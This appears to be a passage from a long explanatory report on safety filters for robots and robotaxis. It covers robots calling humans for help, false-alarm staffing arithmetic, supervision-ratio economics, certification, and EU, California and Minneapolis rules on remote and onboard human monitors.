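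Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. The improvement came mainly from staying on the track. The difference in collisions with the other car wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the difference in safety between the two filters. The smooth filter acted 30.3% of the time and the last-resort filter 19.7%, but the smooth filter's changes were much smaller on average. Drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control and were more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter, so how often a filter acts is a poor measure of how much it bothers the operator.

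Auto GCAS deliberately waits until the last moment to intervene, and F-16 pilots might object to a filter that made small corrections earlier. But a racing driver who brakes too late for a corner has little reason to resent a small correction.

With their filters, the humanoid and the racing car each still had a full-time operator, so this arrangement can reduce accidents but not the number of operators.

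### Robots that call for help

To save labour, the robot has to work alone most of the time and call a person only when it needs to. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a way to set the threshold for calling. Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence. The robot discards every step whose confidence is below the threshold. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it calls a person to choose. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot calls if the confidences are 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, but not if they are 0.9 and 0.05.

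To set the threshold, Ren and colleagues labelled the right step in 400 example situations, which took them 1.5 to 4 hours. In one experiment, they wanted the right step to pass the threshold in at least 85% of new situations. Conformal calibration then puts the threshold at roughly the 60th-lowest of the 400 confidence scores that the model gave to the right step. They set it slightly lower to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.

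The robot is guaranteed to settle on the right step at least 85% of the time, provided that new situations resemble the examples and the person always answers correctly. The guarantee holds even if the language model is poor, though the robot then calls the person more often. It doesn't cover a robot that drops the bowl, or a wrong answer like the one the Waymo supervisor gave in Austin.

The method also does not limit how often the robot calls for help. In 50 trials, a real arm sorted toy food with a target of 75% of trials completed correctly. It achieved 74%, compared with 38% when it never called, but it called at least once in 92% of the trials. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) adds a limit on how often the robot calls. Sometimes no threshold meets both the target and this limit, and the designers then need a better predictor or have to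 relax one of them.

More recent work deals with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that estimates from such a model's internal signals how likely the job is to fail, so that the robot can stop, backtrack or call for help. *SAFECAST* (2026) sets the alarm threshold from the scores of successful runs, keeping it far enough above their average at each moment of the job that few successful runs would cross it.

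This limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. Ren and colleagues' method instead limits wrong actions, but not how often the robot asks a person for help.

The false-alarm rate in use can differ somewhat from the rate chosen. In *MOON* (2026), a paper on software that follows written directions through buildings, a setting of 10% gave a false-alarm rate of 13% on one set of tests, and a setting of 7.5% gave 8% on another.

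Alarms can also come too late for a person to help. The detector in *LM-X* (2026), set to raise a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning before a failure. The remote supervisor in the braking example needed 1.5 seconds just to react. The robot therefore has to stop by itself before calling a supervisor.

There is also no point in a robot calling a person who can't help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to call when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors, while also checking the robot's object labels. With fixed rules, such as calling after barely moving for 12 seconds, the robot called 17 times per ten-minute session, and 47% of the calls led to an intervention followed by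 progress. With the learned rule, it called 10.7 times per session, and 63% of the calls led to an intervention followed by progress.

Multiplying those averages gives about nine unhelpful calls per session under the fixed rules and four under the learned rule. Helpful calls also fell, from about eight to just under seven, yet the robot explored 14% more ground and its supervisors reported a lower workload. The learned rule comes with no guarantee, and the calls were about the robot being stuck or exploring inefficiently, not about danger to people.

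### Thirty-six calls an hour

Even a low false-alarm rate can occupy several supervisors. Suppose a company runs 100 robots, and software checks each one for danger once a second, which makes 360,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, supervisors get 36 needless calls an hour. If each call takes a minute, these take up 0.6 of one supervisor's time. At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, there are 360 needless calls an hour, enough to occupy six supervisors full time.

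Suppose also that a real hazard arises once per 1,000 robot-hours, which for this fleet means once every ten hours.

| False alarms | Needless calls per hour | Supervisors' time needed | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 checks | 36 | 0.6 | about 1 in 360 |
| 1 in 1,000 checks | 360 | 6 | about 1 in 3,600 |

These staffing figures are minimums, because calls bunch up and fully occupied supervisors fall behind.

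Even in the first row, an eight-hour shift brings 288 needless calls and, on average, fewer than one real call. A supervisor who dismissed every call without looking would be right 99.7% of the time. Research on vigilance suggests that people become slow and careless under such conditions, and fighter pilots ignored or switched off warnings that were usually premature. Real calls are also too rare for an employer to tell from them who is still paying attention, so occasional test calls with known answers would help.

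Half of the calls would be real if the software raised only one false alarm in 3.6 million checks. Some published settings produce far more false alarms. If each of the 100 robots does one-minute jobs and 10% of successful jobs raise a false alarm, as in *LM-X*, the supervisors get about ten needless calls a minute.

Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system calls a supervisor, and *LM-X* requires three. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so software that mistakes a shadow for a person in one image will probably make the same mistake in the next two.

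A better remedy in many workplaces is to let the filter act on the alarm and call the supervisor only if the problem persists. A cart could brake at once, wait ten seconds, and call only if the aisle still seems blocked. Many false alarms would then cause a short stop but take none of the supervisor's time. For the remaining calls, the cart would already be standing still, so the supervisor would have time to look properly.

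### People who work offline

Some people make a robot safer without responding to it while it is running, for example by labelling recordings so that software can learn when to call a person. *INSIGHT* (2025) compares detailed labels with cheaper, rougher ones. Detailed labels made the detector more reliable, but rough labels still worked fairly well if the researchers trained and tested the detector on the same kind of label. *FailureSpot* (2026) aims to use less labelling to find the moment when a job fails.

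Workers can also provoke failures to get corrections worth training on. In the twelve-robot set-up described in *HELP*, the person on the floor resets scenes to arrangements in which the robots often fail.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) combines robots' calls for human help with later retraining. The calls join a queue, and the next idle person takes the earliest. The software sets the threshold for calling from successful runs and adjusts it after missed failures and false alarms. The robots are then retrained on the human corrections. After several rounds, they succeeded more than four times as often as with earlier methods that need full-time supervision, and needed less than half as much human intervention.

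People also set the filter's limits. For the switching humanoid, they marked the cabinets, handles and walls in the camera image and chose the 5-centimetre margin. At one standing position they tried, the arm's retreat pose was only 4.9 centimetres from the wrong switch's box, inside that margin. The researchers moved the robot back, and the system now starts only if the retreat pose is at least 10 centimetres from the box.

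Reviewing incidents can lead to changes across a whole fleet at once. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. The recall is a software update, so the cars didn't have to go to a workshop.

People working offline have time to think, but they can't stop an action in progress, so a hazard that nobody anticipated gets past the filter at least once. A mistaken limit also reaches every robot that receives the update.

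### Overrides that confuse the task policy

Any robot may struggle when an override leaves it in a position unfamiliar to its task policy, like the simulated arm that sometimes failed to resume after a filter pulled it back from a vase. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using a robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. It tested two vision-language-action models, with 20 runs for each combination of model, job and training method.

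They trained each model on 200 demonstrations per job. The ordinary demonstrations took the direct path. For InteR-VLA, 150 of the 200 showed other ways to do the job, either curved and sideways paths with nothing in the way or detours around an obstacle. The ranges in the table cover both models and both jobs.

| Demonstrations | Filter | Runs without a collision | Jobs finished without a collision |
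|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 100% | 5–40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 100% | 65–75% |
| Detours around obstacles | Yes | 100% | 75–90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but with ordinary training the arm then failed most of its jobs. One of the two models finished only one run in 20. In a workplace, each of the other 19 might have ended in a call to a human supervisor, so the filter would have prevented collisions but added work for people. Varied training avoided much of that work without extra demonstrations.

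The robot still needed the filter, even after better training. After each kind of varied training, Huang and colleagues ran one of the models on the sponge job without a filter. It avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles, but in only 35% to 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones.

Yu and colleagues let a robot that has failed return to an earlier position while a person puts the objects back in order, for example by picking up spilled marbles. The robot then continues from a situation similar to those in its training.

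### When the person and the filter fail together

A second safeguard adds most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a filter misses one hazard in 50 and a supervisor misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss one hazard in 500. Now suppose half of the filter's misses come from a dirty camera lens, and the supervisor sees the robot's surroundings only through that camera. The supervisor will miss all of those hazards too, so the pair will miss about one hazard in 90 overall.

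The switching humanoid partly has this weakness, because the filter's boxes and the live image in the operator's headset both come from the head camera. A fault while the robot is measuring the scene could misplace the boxes and, if it persisted, also spoil the operator's view. But the boxes stay fixed during an attempt. If the camera failed halfway through, the filter would still protect the wrong switch, and if somebody moved a cabinet, the operator could see the change even though the boxes wouldn't reflect it. Giving either the filter or the operator a separate sensor would further reduce the overlap.

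An outside event can also weaken both safeguards. During the San Francisco power failure, Waymo's cars had difficulty at dark traffic lights, and their supervisors received so many calls that they were slow to answer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued afterwards that the government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for such events, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

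Even with separate sensors, the person may pay less attention because the filter is there. Suppose an operator alone misses one hazard in 100, and a filter catches nine in ten of those. Together they miss one in 1,000. If the operator relaxes and starts to miss one in ten, the two together miss one in 100, no better than the attentive operator alone. Oh and colleagues warn that long-term use of their filter may lead drivers to rely on it too much. Their participants had it for only ten minutes, which is too short to show how much attention would decline over months.

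Supervisors who trust a filter too little step in when they don't need to. A cart that brakes only at the last safe moment looks, until then, exactly like one that hasn't detected the worker, so a careful supervisor will often intervene. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* tested this with simulated robots that failed to detect one obstacle in five. People had to remove any obstacle they thought a robot hadn't detected. When the robots turned away at the last safe moment, people removed an average of 12.5 obstacles per trial that the robots would have avoided anyway. The number fell to 7.3 when the robots turned at the point where that particular person tended to step in, and to 4.7 when they gave every obstacle a wide berth, although the difference between 7.3 and 4.7 could be due to chance. A more conservative filter can therefore save a supervisor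 work, because a robot that hasn't turned by the usual point probably does need help.

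## How the choice shapes deployment

A cart that stays well clear of every obstacle creates less needless work for its supervisor, but a company first has to decide whether to employ a supervisor at all. That decision depends mostly on the company's answers to six questions.

1. Is stopping safe? If so, the robot can stop whenever it is in doubt and wait for a person. If not, it needs some other fallback action, and engineers have to show that this one works.
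2. How many seconds separate trouble from harm? An attentive remote supervisor needs nearly two seconds to start braking a robot, and a distracted one may need seven. When the robot can wait several minutes, a person is often the better judge of what to do.
3. Is there a trustworthy dynamics model? With one, a filter can carry a guarantee. Without one, the company has to measure how many hazards the filter misses, leave the robot more room, or give it an easier job.
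4. How often does the robot need help? This sets most of the wage bill, because a filter that prevents every collision still doesn't free a jammed gripper.
5. How bad is the worst outcome? A filter that misses one hazard in 50 may be good enough for spilled sweets but not for crushed hands.
6. What does the law require? It can demand a person where software would do better, or refuse to count a person as a safeguard.

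### What a higher supervision ratio is worth

Suppose a supervisor costs $30 an hour and a filter costs $5 million to develop. If one person looks after n robots, supervision costs 30 ÷ n dollars per robot-hour.

| Robots per supervisor | Cost per robot-hour | Saved by this step | Robot-hours needed to recover $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10.00 | | |
| 20 | $1.50 | $8.50 | about 590,000 |
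| 40 | $0.75 | $0.75 | about 6.7 million |

A fleet of 100 robots that each run 14 hours a day would recover the money spent on the filter in 14 months if the filter raised the number of robots per supervisor from 3 to 20, but in 13 years if it raised the number from 20 to 40. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take six weeks and 16 months, respectively. A company that already has 20 robots per supervisor would save only another $1.50 per robot-hour, even if one person could supervise an unlimited number.

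A filter is also more likely to help a supervisor go from three robots to 20 than from 20 to 40. A supervisor with three robots is probably watching them, and a filter that brakes reliably lets that person look away until a robot calls for help. The supervisor can go from 20 to 40 only if each robot calls half as often or the calls get shorter. If most calls come from robots that are stuck, a better task policy would help more than a better filter.

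The calculation leaves out accidents, which can outweigh the savings in wages. At a saving of $0.75 per robot-hour, one additional $5 million accident every 6.7 million robot-hours cancels the benefit. But a filter that catches hazards supervisors used to miss may pay for itself even if it saves no wages.

Needless stops also cost money. If a robot earns $20 an hour and the filter keeps it idle 4% of the time, the company loses $0.80 per robot-hour, slightly more than it gains by going from 20 to 40. If certification adds $2 million to the upfront cost, the company needs about 820,000 robot-hours to break even on the first step and 9.3 million on the second.

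### Industrial arms near people

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is the easiest case. Engineers have a good model of it, and stopping is nearly always safe, although an arm that stops while pressing somebody against a table also has to let go. But the small arm in the separation-distance example needed about 35 centimetres of separation, which a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers in under a quarter of a second. No supervisor could react that quickly, so the factory has to choose between a fence and a filter, and it pays people to restart and repair the arm rather than to watch it.

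The choice between a fence and a laser scanner depends on how often somebody has to enter the robot's area. If opening the gate in the fence stops the arm for a minute, and a worker needs to fetch parts six times an hour, the arm stands still for a tenth of its working time. A scanner that stops the arm only when the worker comes close might cut each interruption to ten seconds, or less than 2% of working time. If somebody goes in only once a shift, the scanner would save too little time to be worth buying.

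### Delivery robots on the pavement

Nobody has a good model of the pedestrians around a delivery robot, but the robot's low weight and speed make up for much of this. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 m/s has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 100,000 for a two-tonne car at 10 m/s. The robot can also stop within centimetres once it brakes, so a crude onboard filter prevents most of the harm it could do. The supervisor mainly deals with robots that get stuck, so one person in Seoul can supervise more than 20 robots.

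Waiting for an answer is more dangerous when the robot is crossing a road. At 1.5 m/s, a robot takes nearly seven seconds to cross a ten-metre road. If it stops halfway and waits 30 seconds for an answer, it is standing in traffic. The company therefore needs the robot to resolve any uncertainty at the kerb, where waiting is safe. Even on the pavement, a stopped robot can block someone in a wheelchair.

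Faster robots make more deliveries, but their kinetic energy and braking distance both grow with the square of their speed. Both more than doubled in crowded places when Serve's new navigation model raised its robots' speed there by more than half. At some speed, the operator can no longer rely on the robot being nearly harmless and needs much better evidence that the safety filter works.

### Robotaxis without a safety driver

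Robotaxi companies usually begin with a safety driver, a supervisor who sits behind the wheel of one car. If each supervisor costs $30 an hour, switching to Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per person on duty saves $29.30 per car-hour. This is more than three times the saving from going from 3 robots per person to 20, which explains why companies are so eager to remove the safety driver.

Tesla is gradually removing human monitors from its robotaxis. According to Understanding Robots, it began running a few driverless cars in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, while the rest of its Texas fleet still had monitors in the passenger seat. By April about 25 of its cars there were driverless. It has since registered 158 Cybercabs in the state. These have no pedals or steering wheel, so they can't take a safety driver. In California, regulators still require a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi.

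Zoox's cars in Las Vegas also lack pedals and steering wheels, but the company limits them to trips between destinations on a fixed list. Waymo serves whole cities with around 4,000 vehicles. By the end of July 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver.

Experience with safety drivers only partly prepares a company to operate without them. Understanding Robots points out that a car's record with a safety driver doesn't necessarily predict its record without one. Each time the driver takes over, the company has to estimate what the software would have done next, and it can't check that estimate on the road.

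Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a quiet street, but not in a freeway lane or across the exit of a fire station. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the agency's examples included cars that drove into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. A car can avoid everything in its failure set and still do harm by stopping in front of an ambulance.

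So a robotaxi needs software that can react in the seconds before a crash, and it also needs people who can help in the minutes after it stops. American lawmakers disagree about where those people should be.

### Humanoids and the fallback that falls over

A two-legged humanoid may fall if somebody cuts its power. A rigid rod 1.3 metres tall, about the height of a Unitree G1, takes just over a second to hit the floor if it starts with a five-degree lean, which would barely give a remote supervisor time to react.

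A fall can also do more damage than a collision at walking speed. A 40-kilogram robot with its centre of mass halfway up releases about 255 joules when it falls, while a 100-kilogram cart moving at 2 m/s has 200 joules of kinetic energy.

The simplest way to protect people is to keep them away from the robot. When it falls, it can hit anything within 1.3 metres of its feet, and a worker walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.65 metres during the fall. People therefore need to stay about three metres away, or more if the robot might stumble forwards first. In a factory, the company can mark off such a zone and have the robot sit down or hold on to something before anyone enters. A home seldom has three metres to spare, and a robot meant to help somebody out of bed has to be close to them.

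Manufacturers and standards bodies have treated balance as a separate problem. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit carries boxes in warehouses, was still keeping people out of the robot's work area that year. Keeping people out limits the work Digit can do and gives up part of the reason for building a humanoid, which is that it can work where people do.

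Better fallback actions would help more than additional supervisors. A controller that brings the robot to a steady stance would let people come closer, if engineers can show which states it works from. When the controller can't steady the robot, the last resort is to fall away from the person, as FAITH's simulated robot learned to do. Supervisors can free a humanoid that is stuck, but until there is good evidence that either fallback works, a barrier has to protect the people nearby.

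### What certifiers ask of a filter

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. The industrial standards for it require a company to show that it has reduced risk to an acceptable level. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, relate this requirement to filters by breaking risk into four factors:

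risk = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

R is how often the robot behaves dangerously. P₁ is the probability that such behaviour leads to a critical event, P₂ the probability that the event cannot then be controlled, and P₃ the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

Suppose a cart proposes a dangerous action once every 100 hours, and a worker is in its way one time in 20. The filter and brakes fail to prevent a collision in one of 50 such cases, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury. The risk per hour is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one severe injury per million hours. A fleet of 100 carts running 14 hours a day would cause a severe injury about every two years.

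If the company needs to cut this to one in ten million hours, it can improve any of the factors. Better training would make dangerous actions rarer, and a lower speed would make injuries milder. If the company changes only the filter and brakes, their failure rate has to fall from one in 50 to one in 500. Conformal calibration would need at least 499 recorded dangerous actions to support a miss rate of one in 500, and the company would still have to show that the cart can stop each time the filter refuses an action.

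Certifiers also want to know where the numbers apply, so the company has to specify the conditions in which the robot may operate, such as the kinds of floor and the range of loads, and work out which hazards can arise there. Standards for automated vehicles also require the vehicle to detect when it is about to leave its specified conditions and bring itself to a safe state. A filter enforces limits that people have to specify and justify, and Hess and colleagues stress that it does none of this preparatory work.

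Safety filters fit well with one recommendation in several recent standards and guidance documents on AI, which is to monitor learned controllers continuously and intervene when they depart from expected conditions. One of these documents, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, requires logic that keeps a learned component within set limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI. A barrier function with a braking controller closely matches that description, but a filter like FAITH matches it less well because it is itself a neural network, and a certifier could ask what limits it.

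Hess and colleagues write that a filter ideally reduces P₂ to zero. That requires complete knowledge of the disturbances and exact measurements, so on a real machine a filter can reduce P₂ but not eliminate it. They also warn that proving the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller that the filter guards. If so, the company pays for that proof and still has to validate the controller.

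It is therefore unclear whether the filter reduces testing overall. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of testing to demonstrate an acceptable accident rate. Waymo has now driven that far, but most companies can't do so before they launch. One proof that covers a class of similar situations could replace many of those miles. Companies that often update their task policy would probably benefit most, as long as the certifier doesn't require a new assessment of the unchanged filter each time.

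### European rules for people and filters

The EU's Machinery Regulation limits what a company can leave to human supervisors by requiring a mobile machine's own control system to perform its safety functions.

Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The article doesn't set a ratio of supervisors to machines or require someone to watch each machine all the time. Stopping a humanoid in a safe state would be hard with a simple power switch.

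This article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists by purpose, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same law largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope so that manufacturers would not face two overlapping sets of rules.

Human oversight requirements for robots will return through the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and these must reflect the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 14. They must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A company designing a robot today therefore knows roughly when the rules will take effect,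 but not exactly what a supervisor will need to be able to do.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also clarifies which software counts as a safety component, a category that can make AI high-risk. The test is whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant only for automation or efficiency doesn't qualify. A learned safety filter plainly meets the test, while the task policy it guards may not. A manufacturer could therefore face stricter rules for adding a learned filter than for leaving it out, unless the robot as a whole counts as high-risk anyway. That would be an unfortunate incentive, but the Commission can still correct it in the new requirements.

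### California's law on remote staff

In September 2026 California passed SB 1246, a law on the remote workers who support driverless vehicles. According to two California Legislature analyses, an early version would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, and a later amendment relaxed this to one for every five. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty under the first ratio and 600 under the second, compared with Waymo's 70.

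The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio had no connection to how often vehicles request help. This objection is sound for ordinary days. A company whose improved software halved its cars' requests for help would still have had to employ as many remote staff, so it would have saved nothing on their wages.

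A fixed ratio makes more sense when every car calls at once. With 30-second calls and three cars per person, the last car waits a minute and a half. With 43 cars per person, it waits more than 20 minutes. Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, had this kind of failure in mind. In the press release *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, he says that the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, and that emergency responders waited up to 53 minutes to reach a company.

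According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the final law requires companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may have at once. The digest mentions no ratio. Companies must also send a technician immediately after a crash or when emergency services ask for one, and tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a fleetwide failure. The law takes effect on 1 July 2028. Communications capacity won't shorten the queue if too few people are there to answer, but technicians on the ground can move a car that nobody can move remotely.

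The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) analyses the bill as amended in June, which would require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The bill distinguishes a remote driver, who brakes or steers in real time, from a remote assistant, who only advises the car. If the final law keeps this distinction, the location rule would not apply to Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, whom the earlier version of the bill would have covered.

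According to Legal 500, since July 2026 companies have had to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official request. Under the new law, a company can also owe up to $10,000 for a vehicle that blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. That sum would pay a $30-an-hour supervisor for over 300 hours, so a company that expects such incidents has a reason to hire supervisors.

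### Federal standards for the vehicle itself

Federal regulators are focusing on what the car can do. NHTSA plans performance standards based on "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*). The agency is starting with a request for public comment. It is also putting $5 million into a three-year partnership with an industry standards group to gather data (Land Line, *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*, 2026).

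NHTSA is removing rules that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that systems on board the car would have to control the brakes, and that a system able to send braking signals only from outside would not be enough. Europe has taken much the same position on mobile machinery. There is little alternative to onboard control when there are only seconds to react.

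The proposed rule would measure stopping distance from the moment the software sends the braking command. A car with excellent brakes could therefore pass even if its software detects pedestrians too late. The planned competency tests will have to cover detection.

They may also need to cover the handover to people. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that manufacturers should demonstrate what a car does when a police officer's directions conflict with a traffic signal, and that regulators should know exactly which actions a remote assistant can authorise. The Austin school bus case supports this, since a remote assistant's answer sent a correctly stopped car past the bus. Senator Edward Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing a bill on where the staff work, what qualifications they need and how much connection delay is acceptable.

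### Should every robotaxi carry a person?

Minneapolis came close to requiring a human monitor in every robotaxi. On 1 October 2026 its city council voted 7–6 for an ordinance that would have required a licensed driver on board, paid at least the minimum wage, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles* reports that it would have been the first American city to impose such a rule. Cybercabs and Zoox's cars could not have complied because they have no pedals.

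Supporters were largely concerned about jobs. Robin Wonsley, who helped write the ordinance, said it would protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers in the city, according to Mass Transit's *There’s one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*. Waymo called the measure a de facto ban. Both could be right, because if the rule kept Waymo away, existing drivers would keep their passengers. If Waymo came anyway, some of those drivers could work as monitors.

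The jobs argument can hold even if monitors don't make the cars safer, but only if the city is willing to accept higher fares or lose the service in exchange for the jobs. At $30 an hour, half an hour of a monitor's time adds $15 to a ride, while Waymo's current remote staff would cost about 90 cents per ride at the same rate. A city could support displaced drivers in other ways. The mayor, Jacob Frey, compared them to elevator operators, whose work also disappeared.

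Opponents cited crash records. At the public hearing, one resident quoted Waymo's figure that its cars have 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. Streetsblog reported that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, found 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police. These large differences are a strong reason not to replace robotaxis with ordinary taxis.

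Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers don't show how much a monitor would add. That would require comparing the same cars with and without a monitor. Suppose a driverless car has one serious crash per million miles and a monitor would prevent half of them. At 20 miles an hour and $30 an hour, monitoring costs $1.5 million per million miles, or $3 million for each crash prevented. If the monitor prevents only one in ten, the cost rises to $15 million per crash prevented. Research on attention suggests the share could be low, since the monitor of a very reliable car has almost nothing to do, and the supervisor in the Tempe crash was watching a video.

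A person on board would be more useful once the car has stopped. A monitor could move it out of a fire engine's way within seconds, or follow a police officer's gestures. Critics of robotaxis have good evidence that such situations cause trouble, including NHTSA's letter and the long waits in San Francisco. Streetsblog points out that crash statistics largely miss this kind of harm. But a technician who can reach the car quickly provides some of the same help and can serve many cars. How well California's approach works will depend on the response times its motor vehicle department sets.

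Drivers also do things for passengers that no filter does, such as helping an elderly person with shopping. But some passengers prefer no driver. In his veto letter, quoted in CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, Frey mentioned drivers who had cancelled disabled people's rides because of a wheelchair or service animal, and testimony about sexual assaults.

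A licensed monitor in the car gives the police and the courts a person to hold responsible, but that person may have had little chance of preventing the harm, which weakens the case for using monitors to provide accountability. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors charged the supervisor and not Uber, although the company had switched off the car's own emergency braking. Penalties on the operating company, like those in California, put pressure on whoever chooses the software and the number of staff.

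Frey vetoed the ordinance the day after the vote. On 15 October the council voted 7–5 to override him, two votes short of the nine it needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Wonsley had said she would then propose a separate resolution on rideshare jobs. Neighbouring St. Paul has ordered a study of how driverless cars would affect safety, emergency services, drivers and disabled people. Its council president has not ruled out requiring monitors, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.
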